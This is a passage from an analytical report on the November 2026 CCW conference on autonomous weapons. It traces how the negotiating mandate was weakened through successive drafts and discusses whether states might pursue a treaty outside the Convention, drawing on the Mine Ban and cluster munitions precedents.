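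The conference started badly. On the first day, 16 November, Russia held up the agenda in a dispute about the rights of observers, as described in Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter for the advocacy group Lex International, followed what happened to the proposed mandate during the rest of the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives this sequence:

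| When | Proposed task | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A clear majority supported it |
| Thursday evening | The same, with the key words in square brackets | "Consider and formulate" appeared as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | It would mainly specify and codify existing law |
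| Friday night | Work on an instrument with binding and non-binding parts | The commitment to a protocol weakened and then disappeared |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The question of binding force moved to a later meeting |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone |

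Løvold reports hallway talk among delegates that the Russians had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. This is secondhand, and he supports a treaty, so his judgement of the two governments' motives deserves some caution. The successive drafts are better evidence because they show which words were in dispute. By 2:00 the text no longer committed anyone to a binding result, and Russia reportedly still refused the words "prohibitions and restrictions", which appear in the CCW's full title.

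The GGE has 2027 and 2028 to produce the instrument. States will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

Switzerland has a point, because the group's old mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument and its new one is to write the instrument. But the new mandate doesn't require the group to include any of the limits in the December draft, and any of the 128 parties can block a provision during the drafting or a binding form at the end. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026, but in den Bosch had already acknowledged in March that states would miss that date.

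### Leaving the CCW

Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), as states have done before. Many governments found Amended Protocol II too weak, so they negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty separately and finished it in 1997. Norway started separate talks on cluster munitions in 2007, after CCW members had failed to agree on negotiations, and states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008.

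Those treaties have clear prohibitions because governments that opposed them could not veto the text. The same governments then stayed out, and Russia, China and the United States have joined neither treaty. Russia has used both kinds of weapon in Ukraine, and the United States has supplied both to Ukraine's army.

A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could include the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, and perhaps numerical limits on area and time. At first it would bind mainly the states that already accept such limits. It could affect other states if their allies refused to host or buy the weapons, or if manufacturers wanted to sell to states that had joined. A CCW instrument could bind Russia and the United States directly, but only to limits both agreed to, and in September they would not accept the word "predictable".
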